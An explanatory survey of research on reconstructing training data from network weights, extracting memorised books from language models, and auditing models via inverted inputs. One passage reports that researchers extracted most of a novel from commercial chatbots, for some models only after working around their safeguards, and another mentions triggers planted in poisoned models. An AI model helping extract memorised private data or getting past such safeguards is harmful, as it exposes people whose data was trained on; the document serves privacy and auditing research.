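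Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Reconstruction*, show that adding weights to this two-weight classifier does not help recover its training examples if the network stays linear. With a hidden layer of 1,000 linear units, the same problem has 3,000 weights and 3,000 equations, but the equations determine only the two numbers in Σ λᵢyᵢxᵢ.

### Images that fit equally well

ReLU networks are not linear, but Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025), in *No Prior, No Leakage*, found a similar ambiguity in them. As long as an input changes without switching any hidden unit on or off, the gradient with respect to the weights is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Suppose two training images have the same label and activate the same units. Then

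λ₁∇_θΦ(θ; x₁) + λ₂∇_θΦ(θ; x₂) = (λ₁ + λ₂)∇_θΦ(θ; x̄)

where x̄ is the average of the two images, weighted by their multipliers. An attacker could find the average instead of the two originals and fit the weights just as well. The reverse is also possible: one image can be split into two by adding a pattern to one copy and subtracting it from the other, if neither change switches a unit.

Refael and colleagues prove that the alternatives can be very different from the real data. Their main theorem assumes a ReLU network with one hidden layer that satisfies the KKT conditions exactly, and training examples that do not span the input space. For any distance r, there is then another set of inputs that fits the weights, lies entirely on the margin and has no member within r of any training example. The proof uses the fact that each hidden unit's input weights are a combination of training examples.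 Adding any amount of a pattern at right angles to all the examples to an input therefore has no effect on any unit.

The assumption about the data is easy to meet, since 500 CIFAR-10 images can span at most 500 of the 3,072 input dimensions. However, the theorem does not strictly cover the networks of Haim and colleagues, which have two hidden layers. A more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes the attacker has no prior knowledge of the data. Anyone who attacks an image classifier knows the range of pixel values, which excludes the distant alternatives but may leave many closer ones.

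Refael and colleagues tested how much this knowledge matters. They trained a network on 500 random points at distance 1 from the origin, then started the search from candidates at various distances. All the runs reached nearly the same objective value, between 330 and 332, but the recovered points were further from the training data when the starting distance wasn't 1. They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 images after adding a constant to every pixel, and attacked them without a penalty on pixel range. With a shift of 0.5, the reconstructions kept only vague features of a few training images, and with a shift of 5 the attack failed entirely. Many of the reconstructions looked like averages of several images, as expected from the merging argument.

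When Shen and colleagues ran the original attack on networks trained on 500 images, the objective kept falling, but the candidate images first moved closer to the training images and then drifted away. A better fit to the weights therefore did not reliably mean a better reconstruction.

Refael and colleagues also claim that longer training makes a network less vulnerable. For networks that approximately satisfy the KKT conditions, their theorems guarantee more distant alternatives as the approximation improves. But a search may not find these alternatives, and the experiments they describe do not vary the length of training. Haim and colleagues did vary it and found that more training improved the reconstructions, so the direct evidence currently favours their view.

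### Conditions for a unique answer

Shen and colleagues asked when the equations have only one solution. They studied networks with one hidden layer whose units raise their weighted sum to a fixed power, α, so the network is linear when α = 1. When α = 2, the equations determine only the table Σ λᵢyᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ, which records how input values vary together. Positive examples at (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with a multiplier of 1, give the same table as positive examples at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), so the equations for a quadratic network cannot show which pair it was trained on.

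For α of 3 or more, they prove that the weights determine every example on the margin, apart from the order. The theorem assumes that:

- the weights satisfy the KKT conditions exactly;
- the training examples all have length 1, and none is a combination of the others;
- the hidden units are numerous and varied enough to determine a certain polynomial.

The last assumption is very demanding because, for inputs with d values and α = 3, the network needs at least d(d + 1)/2 hidden units. That is about 308,000 for MNIST and 4.7 million for CIFAR-10, compared with 1,000 per layer in the experiments. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so smaller networks might also have unique solutions.

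The theorem is compatible with the one by Refael and colleagues, even though linearly independent examples usually leave part of the input space unspanned, which is the situation where they find distant alternatives. The results differ because the networks use different hidden units. In a ReLU network, averaging two images with the same active units leaves their combined contribution to the weights unchanged. In a cubic network, averaging changes the contribution because it depends on the square and cube of each unit's weighted sum. Most practical networks use ReLU or similar functions, so uniqueness in cubic networks offers little assurance about them.

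Even if the solution were unique, the attacker would still have to find it. Shen and colleagues improve the search by splitting a candidate in two when it gets stuck. They used a related attack on networks trained on 100 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10, and selected 25 of the better reconstructions for each dataset. Splitting improved 21 of the 25 for both datasets. It made little difference to the CIFAR-10 images that the attack had recovered poorly.

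Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees*, prove that a related attack recovers every training example approximately, including those far from the margin. Earlier work had given such a guarantee only for infinitely wide networks. Their theorem requires more specific conditions:

- Training changes only the last layer, and the first layer keeps its random starting weights.
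- Training minimises squared error and reaches an exact minimum.
- The hidden units use a smooth, bounded function such as the sigmoid, not ReLU.
- The examples all have the same length and are at least a distance Δ apart.
- Every example has a coefficient in the weights that is not too close to zero.
- The attacker knows how far training moved the weights, and solves the search problem exactly.

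If the network is wide enough, with high probability every training example has a recovered example within Δ of it. The recovered example can still be a poor copy if the training examples are far apart. A stricter tolerance requires a wider network, and the required width also grows quickly with the size of the training set. If all the true and recovered coefficients have the same magnitude, doubling the number of examples multiplies the main factor in the bound by 16.

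Tansley and colleagues went beyond these assumptions in their experiments. They attacked ReLU networks with up to five layers, trained on 10 or 100 CIFAR-10 images, and got better reconstructions from wider networks. They also simplified the search. Without weight decay, every update to the first layer is a combination of training inputs, so the attacker can work out the space the inputs lie in from the total change in that layer. For 100 images, restricting the search to this space reduces the unknowns from 307,200 pixel values to 10,000 coordinates. The attacker must know the starting weights, which are public if the network was fine-tuned from a published model.

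### The choice of optimiser

The equation used by Haim and colleagues depends on training by gradient descent, but developers often use other optimisers (rules for turning gradients into weight changes). In *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?*, Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum (2026) compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately, and Muon, a newer method that treats each layer's weights as a matrix.

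In theory, SGD, Adam and Muon each keep a different measure of weight size small. SGD keeps the sum of squares small, as in the problem above, and its KKT equation involves the exact proportions of all the weights. An idealised Adam keeps the largest absolute weight small. Its KKT equation requires the sum over training examples to be zero for every weight below the maximum size and to have the right sign for weights at the maximum, but does not use the relative sizes of the weights. Muon falls between the two, because its equation depends on the direction in which each layer's matrix stretches its input most.

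Habani and colleagues adapted the attack to each optimiser and trained networks on CIFAR-10 images of animals and vehicles until the loss was below 10⁻⁸. The table shows the average structural similarity between the best 30 reconstructions and their matching training images. A score of 1 means the two images are identical, and the researchers treat reconstructions scoring above 0.4 as recognisable.

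| Training images | SGD | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.449 | 0.181 | 0.585 |
| 100 | 0.623 | 0.149 | 0.698 |
| 500 | 0.234 | 0.137 | 0.613 |
| 1,000 | 0.300 | 0.120 | 0.419 |

Adam had by far the lowest scores with up to 100 images, and it was also lowest in every other architecture Habani and colleagues tested. SGD and Muon differed little with 100 images but a lot with 500. They attribute this partly to speed, since Muon approaches its limit in far fewer steps. This explanation, that a network leaks more as it gets closer to its limit, is hard to reconcile with the claim about longer training in *No Prior, No Leakage*, which Refael and Lindenbaum also worked on.

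The results for SGD also suggest that how much an attacker recovers may depend heavily on the effort spent on the search. In their main comparison, Habani and colleagues attacked the networks that Haim and colleagues had trained on 500 images. The best 30 CIFAR-10 reconstructions averaged only 0.229 without a prior and 0.234 with the pixel range as a prior. Haim and colleagues had found many recognisable images in a network of the same kind, but they had used 100 runs with different settings.

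Networks trained with Adam consistently resist this family of attacks, but the explanation is less certain. The theorem behind it covers an idealised Adam, and the supporting theory assumes smooth networks, whereas the experiments used ReLU networks. The KKT point must also satisfy a technical regularity condition. Under these conditions, 500 CIFAR-10 images on the margin would give at most 500 independent equations for about 1.5 million unknowns. But the same result implies that all except at most 500 of the network's weights have exactly the same absolute value, and a network trained for a practical length of time is unlikely to come close to that. Its weights could therefore contain information that a different attack would use. Habani and colleagues say that they offer no formal privacy guarantee. The Muon networks were also trained with a mixture of optimisers, with SGD used for the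 input and output layers.

### An attacker who knows all but one example

*Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) considers a much better-informed attacker, who has the weights and all but one of the training examples and tries to recover the missing one.

Logistic regression, a linear classifier with a constant term, shows how much this knowledge can help. For each example, let e be the model's confidence in the positive class minus the correct value, which is 1 or 0. The example contributes e·x to the gradient for the weights and e to the gradient for the constant. At the minimum, the contributions of all the examples, plus a known term for any weight decay, add up to zero. The attacker adds up everything known, and the missing example must supply whatever cancels it. If that is (0.06, −0.12) for the weights and 0.3 for the constant, the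 missing input is

x = (0.06, −0.12) / 0.3 = (0.2, −0.4)

Because e is positive, we also know that the missing example's label was negative. Deep networks have no such formula, so Balle and colleagues train a second network to reconstruct the missing example from the weights. It learns from many models trained for this purpose, each on the known data plus a different substitute for the missing example.

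Knowing the rest of the data does not always help this much. In the two-dataset example, suppose the attacker knows only the positive example, (1, 1), and the limiting weights, (1, 0). The KKT conditions fix the negative example's first value at −1, but its second value could be zero or any positive number, because the multipliers are also unknown.

Few real attackers would know 499 of 500 private photographs, but this worst case is useful for testing defences. If an attacker who knows that much cannot recover an example, someone with the same weights and less knowledge of the data cannot either. The setting also matches the way differential privacy limits the influence of any single record. A successful attack in this setting is much weaker evidence of danger, because the recovery may have depended mostly on the data the attacker already knew.

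### How far these conditions are from large models

Golbari and colleagues write that these reconstruction attacks have been limited to at most a few thousand training examples and mostly to simple, fully connected networks. Haim and colleagues found convolutional networks harder to attack even at small scale. Large deployed models usually have connections that skip layers, which break homogeneity, and developers often stop training long before the weights approach a limit.

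The number of unknowns also grows quickly. ImageNet's main training set has about 1.3 million photographs. At 224 by 224 pixels, they contain nearly 200 billion colour values, or almost 2,000 for each weight of a network with 100 million weights. No method could solve for all these values from the weights alone. Recovering a few photographs might still be possible, because some examples have much larger multipliers than others and real photographs are far less varied than arbitrary lists of numbers. Shen and colleagues conjecture that some examples remain approximately recoverable when there are too few equations to recover the whole set, but have not proved it.

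The same equation is easier to use when the attacker already has candidate records. Golbari and colleagues start with a pool that contains at least part of the training set, compute each record's gradient and solve only for the multipliers. Records with large multipliers are probably members of the training set. If there are fewer records than weights and no gradient is a linear combination of the others, at most one set of multipliers fits exactly. The attack worked on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and two similar datasets. It only tests whether candidate records were in the training set.

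Among realistic cases, fine-tuning a public model on a small private dataset comes closest to meeting the conditions for reconstruction. The starting weights are known, the model may have far more weights than the private dataset has values, and developers may train until the model fits every example. A hospital that fine-tunes an image model on a few hundred scans and then publishes the weights would have more reason for concern than a company that trains a model of the same size on millions of photographs.

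## What can be recovered from language models and image generators?

Language models and image generators can reproduce some of their training examples, often in response to an ordinary request. Researchers have recovered most of one novel from three commercial language models and nearly all of it from a model with public weights. They recovered little of most other books. Reproduced text is evidence of memorisation only if the model is much less likely to produce comparable text from outside its training data.

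Generative models have no label for each person that model inversion could aim at, but a memorised example can come out directly as an output. Getting a model to do this is called extraction. (Recovering a user's prompt from its embeddings, the lists of numbers a model computes from it, is a different problem, because the prompt need not be training data.)

### What counts as extraction

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and a decoding rule picks one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while top-k sampling draws at random from the k most probable. The model then adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process.

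The usual test, as *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes it, takes 100 tokens of training text and gives the model the first 50, called the prefix. Extraction succeeds if the model continues with the other 50, the suffix. Under greedy decoding the answer is yes or no. Under sampling, the suffix has a probability:

p = Pr(s₁ | prefix) × Pr(s₂ | prefix, s₁) × … × Pr(s₅₀ | prefix, s₁, …, s₄₉)

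Here s₁ to s₅₀ are the tokens of the suffix. Anyone with the weights can compute p exactly by running the model once over the known text. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 90 per cent, p is only about 0.5 per cent. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, count a suffix as extracted if p is at least 0.1 per cent, which requires a typical probability of about 87 per cent per token.

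The definition also needs a rule for what counts as a match. Most studies require an exact match, but some allow a few changed tokens. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) notes that exact matching can miss output that reproduces the meaning of training data in different tokens. For an image generator, a caption can replace the prefix, and the rule has to allow small differences because a generated image rarely matches a training image in every pixel.

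In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and co-workers extracted training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, using text from the internet as prefixes. According to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), early attacks recovered hundreds of verbatim sequences, some rare and sensitive. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) reports that later studies found extraction increases with model size, prefix length and how often a text is repeated in the training data. In 2023, Carlini and co-workers extracted training images from the image generator Stable Diffusion, and Milad Nasr and co-workers extracted training text from ChatGPT. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models memorise between 0.1 and 10 per cent of their training sequences.

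### Some books and not others

An average like this can hide large differences between texts, so Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 200 books individually on 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They moved a 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time, which gave about 27,000 overlapping sequences for *The Great Gatsby*. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that lie in at least one suffix with a probability above a chosen threshold.

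The table compares *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel. Both are in Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books used to train all three models.

| Model | Book | Coverage at p ≥ 1% | Coverage at p ≥ 10% | Coverage at p ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
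| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B reproduced only about 0.6 per cent of randomly chosen Books3 sequences, but had memorised nearly all of *Harry Potter* and George Orwell's *1984*. Most of the 200 books had coverage below 2 per cent, even at the 0.1 per cent threshold. These figures also depend on prefix length. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage rose from about 12.5 per cent with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80 per cent with 800-token ones.

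The coverage test supplies 50 tokens of the real text each time, so high coverage does not mean that someone could obtain the book. Cooper and colleagues therefore tried to generate *Harry Potter* from its opening words, "Mr. and Mrs. D". They used beam search, which keeps several probable continuations at each step and involves no randomness. The model wrote 50 tokens at a time and soon had only its own output to continue from. The researchers regularly intervened only to insert the next chapter heading when the model stopped generating text. The output nearly matched the whole 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match.

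Duplication probably explains much of the difference between books, since people quote famous novels all over the internet. The best evidence comes from Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books. The only passages it reproduced from one book in Books3 were widely copied quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. The seven largest models in the study also memorised the same two regions of *Beloved*, which both contain famous quotations. But nobody varied the number of copies in these models' training data to test this. Training choices evidently matter too, since newer Llama models generally memorised more of a given book than older ones of similar size.

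### Models behind a commercial service

Commercial chatbots are harder to test because users can't see the probabilities and developers train the models to refuse some requests. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four such models the opening of a book, asked for a continuation, and kept asking for more. They then measured how much of the book the models reproduced in long, nearly verbatim stretches.

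For *Harry Potter*, the best runs recovered 95.8 per cent of the book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok complied with a direct request, but Claude and GPT-4.1 complied only after the researchers worked around their safeguards. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. Across eleven books in copyright, most attempts recovered 10 per cent or less.

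Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model and warn against treating the figures as a ranking. A low figure may also reflect a refusal rather than a lack of memorisation. The researchers ran the experiments in August and September 2025, so the results do not cover newer models. The results show that safeguards around a model can fail to block memorised text.

These books are also easier to extract than a private email would be. An attacker probably does not have the email's opening lines, and the training data may contain only one copy. The early attacks recovered rare and sensitive sequences, so some such text can be extracted, but success with a bestseller is weak evidence of how much.

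### When is reproduction evidence of memorisation?

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) argue in *How much do language models memorize?* that producing a text does not prove that a model memorised it. A model may correctly answer "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" because it can do the arithmetic, even if the same question and answer were in its training data.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, respond with a comparison. They compute p for training texts and for similar texts that the model cannot have seen, and count a training text as memorised only if its probability is higher than predictability can explain. For a text with probability p, their test computes

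(1 + number of unseen texts with a probability of at least p) / (N + 1)

where N is the number of unseen texts. If the text being tested were an unseen one drawn in the same way, a value of 0.01 or less would occur at most 1 per cent of the time. With 5,000 unseen texts, the smallest possible value is 1/5,001, or about 0.02 per cent.

They applied this to OLMo 2 32B, a language model with public training data, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from entries dated after it. With greedy decoding, the model correctly produced a 10-token suffix for 7.54 per cent of the training passages and about 1.84 per cent of the others, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions could be ordinary prediction. Matches on 50-token suffixes were rarer but much better evidence of memorisation. The rates were 0.74 per cent for the training passages and about 0.04 per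 cent for the others, and the one match among the later passages turned out to be older text.

The researchers also matched books in Llama 3.1 70B's training data with later books by the same authors. They removed quotations of older works from the later books and used the highest probability of any remaining passage as the threshold. This threshold was between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, so a passage could exceed it even if nobody would ever see the model produce it. If the model produces a passage with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95 per cent chance of seeing the passage takes about 3,000 attempts when p is 0.1 per cent, but about 3 × 10²¹ when p is 10⁻²¹.

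Cooper and colleagues therefore count text as *extractable memorisation* if it passes the comparison with unseen text and a fixed procedure can produce it with near certainty within a realistic number of queries. Judged by the comparison alone, the model had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*. With a limit of 100,000 queries, only 12.3 per cent was extractable word for word, or 18.7 per cent with up to five token edits.

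The larger figure is less certain because it depends on a single later book by the same author. Years of reviews and summaries could also make an older bestseller's names and plot easier to predict, even where the model did not memorise the wording. But at a threshold 100,000 times higher, 55.6 per cent of the book still passes.

Images need the same kind of comparison, given the unseen faces that a diffusion model reproduced almost perfectly in the earlier experiment.

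### How much fits in the weights?

Morris and colleagues also measured how much a language model can memorise in total. They trained small models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by storing them. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. Since 2¹¹ = 2,048, each token carries 11 bits of information and each sequence carries 704 bits.

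A model that gives a text probability p can be used to compress it to about −log₂ p bits. If a random sequence is 704 bits long and a trained model gives it a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the sequence needs only 100 more bits, so the model must contain the other 604. Adding up these savings across the training sequences gives the total that the model has memorised. In experiments, this total rose with the number of sequences and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. By that estimate, a model with 6.86 million parameters can store about 35,000 such sequences.

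Other measurements give different figures, which seem to depend partly on what the model has to store:

- *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for invented facts.
- *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 for random labels.
- *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 for one adapter, a small set of extra weights for fine-tuning, and treats this as a lower bound.

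The estimate of 3.6 bits also comes from models with at most about 20 million parameters, so applying it to large models is an extrapolation. Even so, it rules out large models storing all their training data. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens.

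That average is compatible with memorising a whole novel. Suppose a novel has 100,000 tokens, and a model that has never seen it needs 3 bits to encode each one. Storing the novel would take 300,000 bits, about a millionth of the estimated capacity of a 70-billion-parameter model. Capacity therefore limits how many books a model can memorise, but doesn't prevent it from memorising any particular book.

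For real text, Morris and colleagues count as memorised only the information a model holds about an example beyond what a reference model trained on much more data could predict. If the reference model uses 100 bits to encode a sentence and the model being tested uses 60, the other 40 bits count as memorised. This separates memorisation of the particular example from general knowledge of the language, but the result depends on the choice of reference model.

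Morris and colleagues also trained models on carefully deduplicated web text. With very small training sets, the models completed every training sequence from a 32-token prefix. As the training sets grew, the success rate fell until it almost equalled the rate on unseen text. They conclude that, with enough deduplicated data, generalisation explains all successful extraction.

Cooper and colleagues object that training data can contain near-duplicates of supposedly unseen text, and that the failure of one extraction method is weak evidence that others would fail. Morris and colleagues also used only 10,000 unseen sequences, too few to detect an extraction rate that is higher for training text by one in 100,000. A difference of that size would amount to 10,000 memorised sequences in a training set of a billion. In some of their models, they could identify training examples very reliably even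 when the extraction rate was zero. Their experiment is better evidence that removing duplicates greatly reduces extraction than that it eliminates memorisation.

### Searching for text instead of asking for it

Activation maximisation on images makes many small changes to pixels. A language model's input consists of tokens, and the model first looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. Backpropagation can give a gradient for the embedding, but a small step in that direction usually produces numbers that do not match any token. Trying every text is also impossible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens.

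A search can instead replace one token at a time, using the gradient to choose promising replacements and then running the model to check them. To favour readable text, it can maximise

a(x) + λ log Pr(x)

where a(x) is the activation of the chosen unit or feature and Pr(x) is the probability that a language model gives to the text x. This is the objective from the first section with fluency as the prior, and as with an image generator, parts of the result may come from the prior.

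Such searches can also look for a prompt that produces a chosen text. In 2024, Avi Schwarzschild and co-workers proposed treating a text as memorised if a shorter prompt can elicit it. Their examples included a famous line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Cooper and colleagues repeated this on Llama 2 13B, then succeeded equally well with a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model was trained. With enough optimisation, the prompt can evidently supply text that the model never memorised.

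Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, avoid generating text altogether. They assume that the attacker has a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, θ₀ and θ₁, and a large public collection of documents. Their method, SELECT, looks for a set of documents B that makes this sum large:

Σ_{x in B} u(x) · (θ₁ − θ₀)

Here u(x) is the change in the weights that a training step on document x would produce. The sum is large when training on the chosen documents would move the original model towards the fine-tuned one. To save computation, SELECT uses only the last layer and compresses the gradients. It also estimates the gradients at several points between the original and fine-tuned weights, and accounts for the documents it has already chosen. Taking the documents with the highest individual scores gave a repetitive set that did worse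 than a random one.

In one test, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on 10,000 news items to sort news into four topics. They then used SELECT to choose 1,000 passages from Wikipedia and labelled them with the fine-tuned model. A new model trained on those passages was 80 per cent accurate, compared with 66 per cent for one trained on randomly chosen passages and 88 per cent for one trained on the real data. They labelled the random passages the same way, so the gain of 14 percentage points came from the selection.

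The Wikipedia passages that SELECT found were useful substitutes for the original data, but none of them was in the training set. They were hardly closer in meaning to the news items than random passages were (a distance of 1.07 compared with 1.11). When the researchers added the real training data to the public collection, the selected set moved closer to the original as the share of real data rose. The method can therefore help to locate training documents that are already public, but it cannot reveal a private document that is missing from the collection.

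### Encoders trained without labels

Some image models, called encoders, turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use, rather than a label or another picture. This list is called a representation. Self-supervised training teaches an encoder, without labels, to give similar representations to different crops of the same photograph. The encoder may then learn a general association, such as between beaches and seabirds, or a specific one, such as between a particular patch of water and the swan photographed on it.

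In *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023) designed a test that separates these cases. They divided ImageNet into three parts and trained one encoder on part A and another on part B. From a photograph in A, they cropped a piece of background without the main object. They gave this crop to each encoder and found the images in the third part with the most similar representations. If most of those images showed, say, a dam, they guessed that the photograph did too.

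Both encoders can guess correctly when the background reveals the object. When only the encoder trained on the photograph is right, memorisation is a likely explanation, although it could also be chance. To estimate the role of chance, the researchers counted how often only the other encoder was right. After 1,000 passes through the data with VICReg, a self-supervised method, only the encoder trained on the photograph was right for more than 15 per cent of the photographs, and only the other encoder was right for under 5 per cent. They conclude that the encoder had memorised at least 10 per cent of its training set in this sense.

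This comes close to the comparison missing for face classifiers. Some of the recovered details were also more specific than ImageNet's labels. For several badger photographs, the background crop led to images of the right species, European or American, although ImageNet has one label for both.

The test also detected memorisation that a common check for overfitting missed. Between 250 and 1,000 passes through the data, the accuracy gap between the two encoders roughly tripled, while the gap between training and test accuracy hardly changed. Increasing the training set from 100,000 to 500,000 images barely changed the result. A supervised classifier showed much less memorisation than VICReg.

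The method is limited as an attack because it requires the exact background of a training photograph, which Meehan and colleagues acknowledge is harder to obtain than the beginning of a text. Bargav Jayaraman and co-workers removed that requirement in 2024 when they adapted the test to CLIP, a type of model trained on captioned images. According to *Captured by Captions* (2025), they used the caption of a training image to retrieve public images and checked how many objects from the original appeared in them. This version counts only objects, so it can miss other memorised details, such as how the objects are arranged or a visual pattern.

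## What have auditors learned from inverted inputs?

Inverted inputs have helped auditors find image classifiers that respond to watermarks, a vision model that links women's names with nudity, and triggers planted in training data. Most of these findings concern the kind of data a model was trained on. Only the work on poisoned language models has recovered individual training examples. Auditors usually formed a suspicion from the inverted input and got convincing evidence from a separate test.

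Ordinary tests can miss these problems because the test data usually come from the same source as the training data. If a classifier recognises photographs of cartons partly by a watermark, and the test photographs carry the same watermark, the shortcut raises the test score.

### Dumbbells with arms attached

In the best-known early case, described in the Google blog post *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) started from noise and searched for images that a classifier would label as dumbbells. The dumbbells came out with muscular arms attached. The only prior was that the image should have statistics like those of natural images, such as similar neighbouring pixels. This prior contains no information about arms, so they must have come from the network.

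Mordvintsev and colleagues guess that the network may never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it, but they do not report checking the training photographs. The generated images show that arms raise the "dumbbell" score, but not that the network fails without them. If a dumbbell alone added 6 to the logit and an arm added 2 more, the search would include both, even though the dumbbell might be enough for a correct answer. Testing the network on photographs of dumbbells lying on a floor would have shown whether it needs the arm to recognise them.

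### Units that respond to watermarks

Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *DORA*, did run such a test. Their method looks for units whose preferences differ from those of the other units in the same layer, on the theory that a unit with an unusual preference may have learned something irrelevant to the task. It needs only the network:

1. Make several synthetic images that strongly excite each unit.
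2. Show unit i's images to every unit in the layer and list the average activations. Call this list rᵢ.
3. Compute the distance between each pair of units, √[(1 − cos(rᵢ, rⱼ))/2], where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The distance is 0 if the lists point in the same direction and about 0.71 if they are at right angles.
4. Use a standard outlier detector to pick out the units furthest from their neighbours.

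In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the synthetic images for one of the outliers, unit 154, contained shapes like Chinese characters, although ImageNet has no category for writing. To test whether the unit detected such characters, Bykov and colleagues added random Chinese characters to copies of ordinary images and measured how well each unit's activation separated the copies from the originals. Unit 154 did best of the 512 units in its layer. A randomly chosen image with characters would activate it more strongly than a randomly chosen image without them 94 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent. Because the characters were random, the unit could not have been responding to a particular word.

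When the researchers fed the synthetic images for this group of units back into the network, "carton" was among the most common labels. Earlier work had found that ImageNet classifiers associate cartons with Chinese watermarks, so the two results support each other.

A similar unit in another network, DenseNet-121, detected Latin text. The researchers found it only after widening their search from the 10 most unusual units to 35. They then fine-tuned all the network's weights on chest X-rays, and the unit's score for detecting text fell only from 0.84 to 0.81. A hospital that starts from a public model may therefore inherit a text detector that its own data did not create. The experiment doesn't show whether the diagnoses depended on this unit.

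An unusual unit does not always indicate a fault. In a version of CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, the strongest outlier responded to white backgrounds, and others seemed to detect rare but natural subjects. The method also cannot find a problem that affects most units, because the affected units would not be unusual.

Another CLIP unit shows why an auditor might want synthetic images. Its synthetic image depicted *Star Wars*, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most strongly did not, because ImageNet has no such images. OpenAI has not published CLIP's training data, so the synthetic image gave outsiders a clue about what those data contained, though it did not identify any particular picture.

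### What CLIP associates with a phrase

CLIP can be searched with any phrase, where an ordinary classifier offers only a fixed list of labels. It has an image encoder, V, and a text encoder, T, trained to give an image and its caption similar representations. Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, looked for the image that best matches a prompt p:

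x* = argmaxₓ [cos(V(A(x)), T(p)) − αTV(x) − β‖x‖₁]

A is a random transformation, such as a shift or colour change, TV is total variation, and ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute pixel values. The search used no generator, so recognisable content in the images had to come from CLIP.

Some harmless prompts produced sexualised images. The safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion flagged the results for "A beautiful landscape" as sexualised in three runs that started from different random noise. Kazemi and colleagues also made 100 images for each of nine celebrities and counted how many the filter flagged. They repeated this on three models with the same architecture but different training data. The table shows the average counts.

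| Training data | Flagged per 100 images, five actresses and singers | Flagged per 100 images, four male actors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's private collection | 66.2 | 14.0 |
| LAION-400M, a public collection | 36.8 | 11.0 |
| LAION-2B, a larger public collection | 17.2 | 10.5 |

The averages hide wide variation. With OpenAI's model, the counts for individual women ranged from 9 to 94.

The filter is another neural network and may misjudge synthetic images, but other evidence supports the view that the associations came from the training data. The counts varied greatly with the data, and Birhane and co-workers had already found explicit images in LAION-400M by examining it directly. Bykov and colleagues also found a cluster of units for pornographic content in one of OpenAI's CLIP models. Kazemi and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's training data probably contains a considerable amount of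 such material, which seems reasonable.

A simpler check would have missed the landscape result. The 20 words closest to "a beautiful landscape" in CLIP's text representation were all harmless, such as "scenic" and "mountains". Obscene words appeared only among those closest to the inverted image. Standard accuracy tests would also have missed it, since they measure whether CLIP labels photographs correctly.

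The researchers also looked for gender stereotypes, using a second CLIP model to classify the people in the images. For the prompt "a successful student in university", it classified 98 of 100 images as men. It classified all the images of nurses, kindergarten teachers and midwives as women, and nearly all those of firefighters, construction workers and mechanics as men. When a prompt specified the person's sex, the classification matched it at least 98 per cent of the time, so the second model could evidently tell men from women in these images.

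Like the student prompt, prompts for a person with a low-paying job and for a criminal produced men at least 96 per cent of the time, so the images suggest a general default to men more than a link between men and success. The search also exaggerates small preferences. Suppose the best image of a male student scores 0.31 and the best image of a female student scores 0.30. A search that always found the maximum would return a man every time, even if the training data contained almost as many women. The 98 per cent figure is therefore evidence of a preference for men, but not an estimate of their share of the data.

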